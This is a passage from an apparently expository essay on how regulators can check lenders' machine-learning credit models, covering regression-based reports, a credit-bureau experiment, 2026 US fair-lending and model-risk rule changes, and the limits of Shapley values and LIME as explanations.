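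The regulator can estimate the simple model's loss in Theorem 1 by training a flexible model and a simple one to predict the outcome it cares about, then taking the difference between their mean squared errors. It has no similar way to estimate the loss from a complex model without knowing the lender's target. A cautious regulator may give more weight to the loss it can estimate.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) proposes such a measurement for marketing. It argues that a firm should be able to state its whole targeting policy in a sentence, and that a simple explanation of a black box's output is not enough. The method constructs a class of such policies, finds the best one and compares its profit with that of black-box algorithms. The difference in profit is the cost to the firm, but a regulator deciding under Theorem 1 would need to measure the loss in its own objective.

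A regulator can be sure of what a simple model does and still get a bad model. Theorem 1 assumes that the regulator dictates every weight. If the lender sets the weights instead, it will choose them to suit itself, and the regulator can't object unless it knows what they should be. Leaving out an input can also do harm by itself, as the ban on age did in the blood-pressure example.

In their later work, Gillis and colleagues name three conditions that favour requiring simple models: the loss from simplicity is small, the misalignment is severe, or the regulator knows little in advance about what the training data will show. They add that concerns about artificial intelligence as an existential risk often reflect some combination of these conditions.

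They also suggest a compromise, reporting on some inputs and banning others, for an explainer with too few variables to cover the whole disagreement. In the example with two rescaled variables, the regulator wants a weight of −0.05 on HELOC use and 0.01 on card use, and the lender wants 0.05 and 0.06. A report on HELOC use alone leaves a loss of (0.06 − 0.01)² = 0.0025 from card use. If the regulator also bans card use, the loss falls to 0.01² = 0.0001, provided that no other input can serve as a proxy for it. The lender can still use every other input as it likes. A ban works best on an input that the lender wants to use heavily and the regulator would hardly use at all.

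### Full disclosure instead of a report

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, also argue against restricting inputs, but for a regulator that can see much more. They start with a planner who builds the algorithm herself and places more value on good outcomes for a disadvantaged group. She should still use every informative input, including group membership, to make the most accurate predictions she can. Her concern for equity should affect only how she turns those predictions into decisions. For example, if she weights the disadvantaged group's outcomes by 1.2 and admits other applicants with predicted scores of at least 60, she should admit members of that group with scores of at least 50.

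This seems to contradict Proposition 2, in which a concern about the gap changes the scores themselves. The results differ because Blattner and colleagues' company cares about average scores and can change the gap only through the scores. It cannot set a separate cut-off for each group, because the decision rule would then have to use group membership.

Rambachan and colleagues then consider firms that make their own decisions, including some firms that want to discriminate. When people do the hiring, the regulator faces a "flexibility tradeoff". Each extra characteristic that a firm is allowed to consider helps it predict productivity but also gives it another way to screen out the disadvantaged group. The regulator does not know which firms discriminate or which characteristics predict productivity. The best policy resembles existing anti-discrimination law, and some discrimination remains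 under it.

When firms use algorithms, the regulator can demand the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. It can then check which characteristics predict productivity and require all firms with the same prediction function to follow the same decision rule. Under these conditions, Rambachan and colleagues find that firms should be free to use any predictive characteristic, and that discrimination falls to zero.

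When a regulator sees five coefficients, extra inputs still improve the lender's predictions, but they also give the lender more ways to depart from the regulator's target without changing the report. Theorem 1 in effect describes the flexibility tradeoff for a regulator with partial disclosure.

Full disclosure does not settle every dispute either. Rambachan and colleagues assume that firms and society agree on the outcome to predict, and that applicants with the same characteristics are equally productive on average in both groups. They cite the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of health as a case where the first assumption fails. The parties in the lending example also want to predict different outcomes: repayment in an average year and repayment in a recession. With disclosure, the regulator could see how the lender treats HELOCs, but would still need its own evidence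 on how borrowers with HELOCs repay in a recession.

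## A test on credit scores

Theorems 1 and 2 do not determine how much of the disagreement a few variables can reproduce or how much a simple model loses. Blattner and colleagues estimated both quantities from American credit files.

### The data and the two regulators

The researchers began with about 300,000 files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, including balances, past delinquencies and recent credit inquiries. The model had to predict whether the borrower would repay or default within 24 months, and about 15% defaulted. The lender used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the other 20%.

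The first regulator dislikes gaps between groups, so its loss is the mean squared error plus a penalty on the difference between the average scores of majority and minority borrowers. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classified about 20% of borrowers as minority. This method tends to miss minority borrowers who live in mostly non-minority areas, and these borrowers are more likely to have higher incomes. The credit-scoring models could not use group membership.

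The second regulator cares only about errors in a downturn, while the lender gives a downturn a weight of 20%. The researchers modeled a hypothetical downturn by adding 50,000 files of people who had recently failed to get a credit card and assuming that all of them would default in a downturn and none would in good times.

Each regulator saw a regression of the scores on five variables and a constant. There are about 305 billion ways to choose five variables out of 518, so the researchers used a lasso to find a good set instead of searching for the best one. For the agnostic explainer, the lasso selected variables that predict repayment. For the targeted explainer, it selected variables that predict minority status in the first case and membership in the rejected group in the second. The simple models were also linear regressions on five variables.

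### Gaps between groups

The table shows the results for the first regulator. Each gap is the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points. The lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap | Score gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no check | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, agnostic report | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
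| Complex model, targeted report | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's preferred complex model | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |
| Lender's preferred simple model | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |

The agnostic report closes about 60% of the distance between the lender's score gap and the gap the regulator prefers, and the targeted report closes about 67%. Both reports help a great deal, but choosing the variables to fit the disagreement adds only about seven percentage points.

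The approval gaps make targeting look more powerful than this, because the targeted report's gap of 0.04 points is much closer to zero than 0.87. But the regulator's preferred model would have a gap of −2.33 points, approving minority applicants more often than majority applicants. The targeted report moves the gap about two thirds of the way from 4.55 to −2.33, which happens to be almost exactly zero. With roughly 60,000 test files, each gap also has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the second decimal place means little.

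The paper's introduction says that a very simple model reduces disparate impact "by only 1.0 percentage points". According to the results table, 1.00 is the approval gap that remains under the regulator's simple model. The gap falls by 3.55 points, or by 2.76 points if the lender chooses the simple model. The regulator's simple model even has a smaller score gap than the complex model with the targeted report (3.48 against 3.98 points). The main argument for the complex model in this experiment is therefore that it predicts better.

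Comparing the policies by the regulator's own loss requires the regulator's penalty weight λ. The paper does not report λ, but the table implies a value. Moving from the lender's target to the regulator's raises the mean squared error by λ/2 for each unit by which the score gap falls, so λ is about 2 × 0.0143/0.0921 = 0.31. With this value, the regulator's loss under each policy, minus its loss under its preferred complex model, is as follows.

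| Policy | Regulator's additional loss |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no check | 0.0143 |
| Complex model, agnostic report | 0.0061 |
| Complex model, targeted report | 0.0049 |
| Simple model with the regulator's weights | 0.0144 |

These figures support allowing the complex model with either report. They are also consistent with Blattner and colleagues' remark that the unchecked complex model is only marginally better for the regulator than the simple one.

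The smaller gap comes with less accurate predictions for the lender. Its mean squared error rises by 10% under the targeted report, and the share of the variation in repayment that its model explains falls from 28% to about 21%. Blattner and colleagues call this loss of predictive power small, but a commercially available credit score, used alone in a logistic regression, has the same error of 0.1031. The lender would still choose the checked complex model over either simple model, so both parties gain relative to a ban on complex models.

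A linear model with all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, compared with 0.1103 for the lender's five-variable model and 0.0934 for boosted trees. About 85% of the boosted trees' improvement over the lender's model therefore comes from using more variables, and only 15% from using them in a more complicated way. Nobody can take in 518 weights at a glance, but a regulator can check them all with a computer, so a long linear formula might be a better alternative to the complex model than the five-variable version.

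The regulator's preference also requires the groups' scores to be closer together than their actual repayment rates. The summary statistics give repayment rates of 84.9% for all cardholders and 84.1% for minority cardholders, which would make the lender's ten-point score gap look like a serious error. But the standard deviation given for minority cardholders, 0.431, fits a rate of about 75%, so 84.1% is probably a misprint. At 75%, the groups' repayment rates differ by about 12 points, close to the lender's score gap.

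### What the experiment tests

The researchers computed the lender's response to these checks from Proposition 1 and did not observe a real lender, so the experiment does not test whether lenders behave as the theory predicts. A real lender could care more about approvals than about squared error, or retrain its model differently.

Given Proposition 1, the results for the first regulator depend almost entirely on R, the share of the predictable variation in group membership that the five variables reproduce. The check closes a share R of the difference in score gaps and increases the lender's mean squared error by a share R of the difference in that error. With R at 0.67, the lender's error should rise by 0.67 × 0.0143 = 0.0096, and in the table it rises by 0.0097. The experiment shows that R can be this large with five variables out of 518, which nobody could have known from the theory.

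The agnostic explainer relied on signs of past repayment trouble, such as the percentage of accounts that had ever been delinquent. The targeted explainer added variables about access to credit and its use, such as the borrower's average card limit. The two explainers shared two of their five variables.

One of the targeted explainer's variables records whether the balance of the borrower's most recent premium card is missing, and another records whether its credit line is missing. Their correlations with default match to four decimal places, as do their correlations with minority status, so they are very probably duplicates. If so, the targeted explainer had only four distinct variables and still did slightly better than the agnostic one, and a better search might have widened its lead.

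The agnostic report also contains a coefficient that could cause a false alarm. In the lender's unchecked model, the number of accounts that were ever at least 60 days overdue has a coefficient of −0.27 on predicted default, as if the lender rewarded late payment. Yet the number of such accounts has a correlation of 0.33 with default. The regression also includes the percentage of accounts that were ever delinquent, which measures much the same thing and has a coefficient of 0.26, so neither coefficient can be interpreted by itself. A regulator that had worked out the coefficients of its own target would have expected a negative coefficient here too, of −0.13.

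### The downturn

For the second regulator, the relevant measure is the mean squared error in a downturn.

| Model | Error in downturn | Error in good times | Share of downturn defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no check | 0.1778 | 0.0932 | 64.8% |
| Complex model, agnostic report | 0.1564 | 0.1231 | 64.0% |
| Complex model, targeted report | 0.1555 | 0.1246 | 63.5% |
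| Regulator's preferred complex model | 0.1513 | 0.1305 | 62.1% |
| Lender's preferred simple model | 0.1959 | 0.1044 | 67.8% |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 0.1752 | 0.1333 | 67.7% |

The agnostic report closes about 81% of the distance to the regulator's preferred model, and the targeted report about 84%. In good times, the lender's error rises by 32% and 34% respectively.

Blattner and colleagues explain that targeting adds so little because the variables that identify who might default in a downturn resemble those that predict default in general. Both sets describe a history of credit risk. They constructed the downturn in a way that makes this resemblance likely. The people who default only in a downturn are those who had failed to get a card, and card issuers reject applicants largely for signs of credit risk.

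The constant in the regression is probably another reason. The lender and the regulator disagree about the overall level of risk, and any report with a constant removes that disagreement. The approval figures imply that 28.7% of the test cases default in a downturn and 12.9% in good times, a difference of 15.8 points. Since the lender gives good times a weight of 80%, its average score should differ from the regulator's by 0.8 × 15.8 = 12.6 points. The square of this is 0.016, about 60% of the total disagreement of 0.0265. By this estimate, a report on the average score alone would have removed about 60% of the total disagreement, and the five variables added only 21 to 24 percentage points. The constant doesn't help the first regulator in this way, because it and the lender agree about the average score.

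The checks have much less effect on who gets credit. The paper describes the cut-off as an 85% predicted chance of repayment, but its approval figures for the downturn case imply that every model approves 85% of all applicants. If so, lowering everyone's score changes no decisions, because only the ranking of applicants matters. The agnostic report closes 28% of the gap to the regulator's preferred model in the share of downturn defaulters who are approved, and the targeted report closes 50%. Targeting therefore matters more for approvals than for squared error, though even the regulator's preferred model would cut the share of defaulters approved by less than three percentage points.

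Blattner and colleagues write that both parties prefer the checked complex models to any simple model chosen by a weighted combination of their preferences, but the table does not fully support this. With a weight of 80% on good times, the lender's loss is 0.131 under the targeted report and 0.123 under its own preferred simple model. The claim holds for the simple model the regulator would dictate, which gives the lender a loss of 0.142.

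### Commercial explanation tools

Lenders often buy explanation software from specialist firms instead of running a regression designed by their regulator. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, evaluated several open-source tools and tools from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The study updated research from April 2022.

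The study and the credit-bureau experiment share two authors, so they are not independent. A companion policy report, FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lists the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures as funders of the project.

The variables that matter most for a credit score may matter less for a gap between groups. In the credit-bureau results, the percentage of accounts ever delinquent has a correlation of 0.36 with default but only 0.17 with minority status, while average card limits correlate about equally with both, at −0.20 and −0.18. These results suggest that a lender or regulator testing whether such a tool finds the sources of a gap should change how the model uses the variables the tool names and measure how much the gap changes.

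### What supervisors ask of explanations

Few financial supervisors have issued specific rules about explanations. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025) finds that international standards for managing model risk are mostly high-level, and that the few national authorities with specific guidance tend to concentrate on models that banks use for regulatory purposes. Many existing guidelines don't mention explainability but imply it through requirements for documentation, validation and independent review, which would be hard to meet with complex models.

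The Institute's paper warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and can be used to mislead. It still suggests that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, if banks manage the risks. This resembles the choice in Theorem 1, but a supervisor applying the theorem would also ask whether the model performs well by the supervisor's own objective.

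The paper suggests tighter limits for models that determine a bank's capital. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk and exposure, or set an output floor, a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model predicts. A floor limits the damage from an over-optimistic model even if nobody understands the model. However, the evidence on banks' internal models suggests that minimum requirements can also change which banks find optimistic models attractive.

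American bank regulators have moved towards fewer fixed requirements. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the OCC, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers testing, monitoring, governance and validation, including validation of vendors' products. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

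The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to request information. It applies to other AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, an analysis by the consultancy Patomak. It would therefore cover a credit score from boosted trees. But the OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' game, by contrast, can forbid a model.

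The legal basis for the first regulator's objective has also changed. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. For decades, the federal rules on credit discrimination, known as Regulation B, allowed both kinds of claim. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the rules. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute's text refers to discrimination on certain grounds, not to the effects of a lender's policies.

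The Bureau also worried that lenders might consider protected characteristics to avoid liability for disparate impact. Opponents replied that disparate impact is especially important for automated credit models because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. Some supporters answered that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race.

A regression report that includes group membership can establish the gap in average scores, which is relevant evidence in a disparate-impact case, but not why the lender built the model that way. An honest lender and one that chose its inputs to exclude a group could build models with identical coefficients. Under the new rule, a regulator enforcing federal credit law could use a gap as a reason to investigate, but would need other evidence to establish intent.

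Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not the credit cards in the experiment. Some states also have their own rules, though the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may therefore still need to measure gaps between groups.

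The federal change is in force but faces two lawsuits. Plaintiffs including SolasAI, one of the companies in the FinRegLab study, filed the first in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and written arguments will continue until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if the courts strike down the rule, lenders that followed it in good faith may be protected for that period, because the statute shields lenders who rely on official rules that later turn out to be invalid (National Law Review, *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*).

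## What Shapley values and LIME can certify

A regression report describes how a model treats a whole population, while a *feature attribution* describes a single prediction, such as one applicant's score, by giving each input a number for its contribution. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, also use regressions, so an agent can change the model in some ways without changing the attributions. But because they cover every input, they can reveal things that a regression on a few variables misses.

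### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain how a model classifies an email, for example, an analyst would follow these steps.

1. List the words in the email and create many variants by deleting random selections of them.
2. Run the model on every variant.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original email and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
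4. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, using only a small number of words. The coefficients are the explanation.

The formula only has to be accurate near this one email. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail even there if the model is strongly nonlinear, or if the list of items leaves out what matters. For example, no single patch of a picture explains why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They suggest reporting how well the formula fits the variants, which is a local version of fidelity.

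### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have values drawn from a *baseline*, such as the whole population. Now switch the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values one at a time. The change in v when input j switches is its *marginal contribution*, which can depend on which inputs have already switched. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

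φⱼ = sum over S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of inputs and S runs over all sets that do not contain j.

In the running lending example, the lender wants a HELOC to add 0.10 to the score and the regulator wants it to subtract 0.10. For an applicant with a HELOC and a clean repayment record, the lender's model gives the clean record an attribution of 0.10 and the HELOC 0.07, which together explain the difference between the applicant's score of 0.87 and the average of 0.70. In the regulator's preferred model, the HELOC's attribution is −0.07. The attributions therefore show this disagreement, which a regression on past defaults could not.

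Summarizing the attributions can hide the difference between the two models again. If the regulator sees only the average absolute size of each input's attributions, it will see the same values for both models, 0.10 for the repayment record and 0.042 for HELOCs.

Shapley values also solve a weighted regression, which Lundberg and Lee call KernelSHAP. The analyst runs the model on combinations of inputs switched on and off, as in LIME, but gives a combination with k inputs switched on the weight

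(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With four inputs, each combination with one or three switched on has a weight of 1/4, and each with two has a weight of 1/8. The weight is infinite when all the inputs are on or all are off. In practice this means that the constant must equal the average baseline score and the attributions must add up exactly to the rest of the applicant's score.

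*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, also credits the regression formula to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, who published it in 1988. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the formula again and corrects Lundberg and Lee's proofs where necessary. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so with many more inputs the software has to use a sample of the combinations.

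### Different models with the same attributions

Compare the models x1 + x2 and 2·x1·x2 for a case where both inputs are 1, using a baseline where both are 0.

| Inputs switched on | Score in x1 + x2 | Score in 2·x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the additive model, switching on x1 always adds 1. In the product model, switching on x1 adds 0 if done before x2 and 2 if done after, which also averages 1. The same is true of x2, so both models have attributions of (1, 1). But if x1 falls to 0, the score drops from 2 to 1 in the additive model and from 2 to 0 in the product model. An applicant who used the attributions to predict this drop would be right about the additive model but wrong about the product model.

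LIME can tell these two models apart. With weights of 1 for the original case, 1/2 for each case with one input switched off and 1/4 for the case with both off, a regression with a constant gives each input a coefficient of 1 for the additive model and 4/3 for the product model. But the regression for the product model predicts 1.78 for the original case instead of 2. LIME also loses its advantage with more inputs. With ten, a model has 1,024 scores on these combinations, while the applicant's own score and LIME's eleven coefficients give only twelve equations for them.

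An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose the lender's model also includes the earlier interaction term, 0.4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.3), where x1 is 1 for a clean record and x2 is 1 for a HELOC. Applicants with a past default now score 0.53 if they have a HELOC and 0.63 if they do not, but the Shapley value of HELOC status is exactly zero for all of them. For those with a HELOC, fixing HELOC status at 1 adds 0.07 to the expected score when the repayment record is drawn from the baseline and subtracts 0.07 when the record is fixed at a past default. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so they cancel. A regulator that examined only the Shapley values of applicants with past defaults would wrongly conclude that HELOC status did not affect their scores.

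### The neighbourhood and the baseline

Attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear formula to the model around one case. Their results conflict because the methods differ in the *neighbourhood*, meaning the altered cases on which the formula should fit, and in how they measure errors.

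In their "no free lunch" theorem, d is the largest error that the best linear formula for the model makes over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least d. The proof builds a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation is least accurate. For 2·x1·x2, any linear formula must miss at least one of the four scores in the table by 0.5 or more. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem places no limit on how accurate an explanation can be.

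The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of the explanation methods. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each method rated least important in a model of life expectancy, and counted a smaller change in the predictions as a better result. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when the test replaced these inputs with zero, but two methods that use only the model's gradient at or near the case did best when the test added random noise. An agent that could choose the test could therefore make either kind of explanation look better.

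Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, object to calling Shapley values a local approximation. Shapley values depend on the case's coordinates and the baseline, not on how the model behaves for slightly different cases. The disagreement is partly about the word "local", since KernelSHAP does fit a formula, but it fits that formula to mixtures of the applicant's values and other people's. Bordt and von Luxburg's description is safer for a regulator because it does not suggest that a Shapley value shows what a small change to the case would do.

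Attributions depend on the baseline, even in a linear model. With the whole population as the baseline, the HELOC attribution in the lending example was 0.07. If the lender compares the applicant only with other HELOC holders, the attribution becomes zero, although the model is the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and propose a checklist for reporting them. A principal facing a misaligned agent should also choose the baseline rather than leave it to the agent.

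It should also specify how to fill in inputs that are switched off. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, each is 1 for half of all applicants, and the score is x1. For an applicant with both equal to 1, drawing the missing values from the whole population gives x1 an attribution of 0.5 and x2 an attribution of zero. These are *marginal* Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's formal definition instead draws the missing values from applicants who match on the inputs that are switched on. Since x2 determines x1, these *conditional* Shapley values are 0.25 for each input, even though the model ignores x2. A regulator that had banned the use of x2 would wrongly conclude that the model violated the ban.

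### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues show that averaging over a baseline can hide how a model behaves even when inputs do not interact. Their main theorem covers any attribution method with two properties.

- *Completeness*: the attributions for a case add up to its score minus the average score over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution is the one it would have if its own function were the whole model.

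Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case being explained. Together, the properties determine the attributions of any additive model. In such a model, each input's attribution is its contribution to the case's score minus its average contribution over the baseline, which includes very different cases.

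Two additive models can use income differently and still give it the same attribution for an applicant with median income. In one model, the score rises by 0.1 points for each income percentile up to the 60th and is flat above that. In the other, it falls by 0.1 points per percentile up to the 60th and by 0.2 points per percentile above that. With the whole population as the baseline, income's attribution for this applicant is +0.8 points in both models, but a slightly higher income would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second.

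Bilodeau and colleagues treat the regulator's problem as a hypothesis test. The regulator sees the attributions for one case and applies some rule, possibly with a random element, to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near that case. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest chance of a correct answer among all the models where the score rises. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance among all the models where the score falls. The theorem states that for every rule,

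specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A regulator who ignored the attributions and answered "falls" 30% of the time would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. Attributions are "no better than random guessing" as measured by this sum.

The two income models have the same attributions, so a rule that answers "falls" with probability q for one must do so for the other. The rule is then right with probability 1 − q about the rising model and q about the falling one. At least one of these is no more than 1/2, and including other models can only lower the worst case. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours the regulator might want to tell apart. It keeps each model unchanged near the case and adjusts its slope further away until the average over the baseline gives the desired attribution.

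This construction requires a class of models that can combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can do this. The baseline must also include cases outside the neighbourhood the regulator is interested in.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that attributions are wrong half the time in practice. The worst case matters for certification because the agent chooses the model, but the theorem does not show that the agent would want to choose a bad one. For example, a lender that cares about accuracy would have little reason to penalise higher incomes just to produce a particular attribution.

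Bilodeau and colleagues also study average performance in a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign at least a quarter of the time. The proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, but the statement omits this condition. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the other conditions hold but the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

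Their experiments provide better evidence about ordinary models. The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to changes of that size in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near guessing on images. The experiments used a version of LIME that adds small random noise to the inputs instead of switching them off, which suits questions about small changes.

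The main theorem has several limits.

- It covers marginal but not conditional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but do not prove one.
- It does not apply to LIME or simple gradients, which are not both complete and linear. A gradient does show reliably whether a sufficiently small change in an input matters.
- It assumes continuous inputs. The authors say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which leaves out yes-or-no variables.
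- It does not apply if the regulator knows that the model is linear.
- It concerns the attributions for a single case.

Attributions for several cases can reveal much more. At the 55th income percentile, income's attribution is +1.3 points in the rising model and +0.3 in the falling one, so comparing it with the attribution at the median distinguishes the two models. A regulator with complete attributions for every possible case could recover every score, apart from a constant, by adding up each case's attributions. But it would have as much to read as if the lender had disclosed the scores.

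These mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how well the treatment worked. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because a criterion is either in force or not. But interactions between criteria could still produce the same error, as the interaction between HELOCs and past defaults did.

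### Recovering the lost information

One remedy for hidden interactions is to report how much each input's marginal contributions vary. Kumar et al.'s *Shapley Residuals* (2021), listed in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024), sets out to quantify the limits of Shapley values as explanations. A simple related measure is the typical distance between an input's marginal contributions and their average. For x1 + x2, this distance is zero. For 2·x1·x2, it is 1, as large as the attribution itself. For an applicant with a HELOC and a past default, the HELOC attribution is zero but the distance is 0.07. The regulator would see from this that the HELOC can still affect the output, but not which other input is responsible.

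Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* do. They assign numbers to groups of up to n inputs as well as to single inputs, and order 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values. With two inputs, the number for the pair is

v(both) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(neither),

and each input's own number falls by half of that. The additive model then has 1 for each input and 0 for the pair. The product model has 0 for each input and 2 for the pair.

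Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values of order n faithfully describe any model whose interactions involve at most n inputs at a time. Ordinary Shapley values are therefore faithful to *generalised additive models* without interactions, in which each input has its own curve. For the marginal version, this holds even if the inputs are strongly correlated. But the regulator has to know that the model contains no higher-order interactions, because the lower-order values would otherwise include their effects. It can check by calculating the next order, since the values change only if such interactions are present.

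The number of terms for each case grows quickly. The last row of the table uses the 518 variables in the credit files that Blattner and colleagues studied.

| Inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 518 | 518 | 134,421 | 23,165,737 | about 10¹⁵⁶ |

Including interactions up to second or third order may not be enough. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on very high-order interactions. Günther and colleagues find that, by their measure, a SHAP explanation is uninformative if one knows only that the model is a decision tree.

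Higher orders also cannot separate the two income models. Neither model has interactions, so every order gives the same +0.8 for the applicant with median income. To tell the models apart, the regulator needs attributions at other income levels, or scores for the same applicant with a slightly different income.

### Searching for an unknown problem

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which attributions worked well. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone reading the explanation could see the problem because it listed the misleading words, and the reader knew that those words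 should not matter.

Finding a problem is harder when the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Like the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a blur is not a separate item that an attribution can highlight.

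Feature attributions also suggested that some models relied on a planted signal when they did not. A regulator therefore could not clear or condemn a model based on whether its attributions looked normal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals, and it proposes a way to compare every type of explainer on this task. But researchers can check an explanation against a signal they planted, whereas a regulator has only the lender's model and does not know whether it contains a hidden signal.

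### Questions that attributions can answer

Attributions are more reliable when the principal has a specific question and chooses the method to fit it. Suppose a regulator has banned an input and wants to know whether a lender's model uses it. If the model ignores the input, every marginal contribution of that input is zero, and so is its marginal Shapley value. A single nonzero value therefore proves the model uses the input, provided the attribution is genuine and the calculation is exact. Estimates from a sample of combinations can differ slightly from zero by chance.

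Zero attributions can also certify that a model does not use an input, but only under stronger conditions. If the inputs are statistically independent and the baseline is the whole population, the Shapley value of an input is the sum of its own effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. These parts are uncorrelated, so their sum can be zero for every applicant only if each part is zero. In the HELOC example, the attributions were zero for everyone with a past default but not for applicants with clean records, so checking the whole population would have exposed the effect.

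The same argument gives a limit when the attributions are small but not zero. Let m be the largest number of inputs that interact at once. The part of the scores that depends on the banned input has a standard deviation of at most m times the root-mean-square size of its attributions. For example, if at most three inputs interact and that size is about 0.001, the standard deviation is at most about 0.003. This certifies only that the model makes little use of the input itself. It doesn't limit gaps between groups, which the model can create through proxies.

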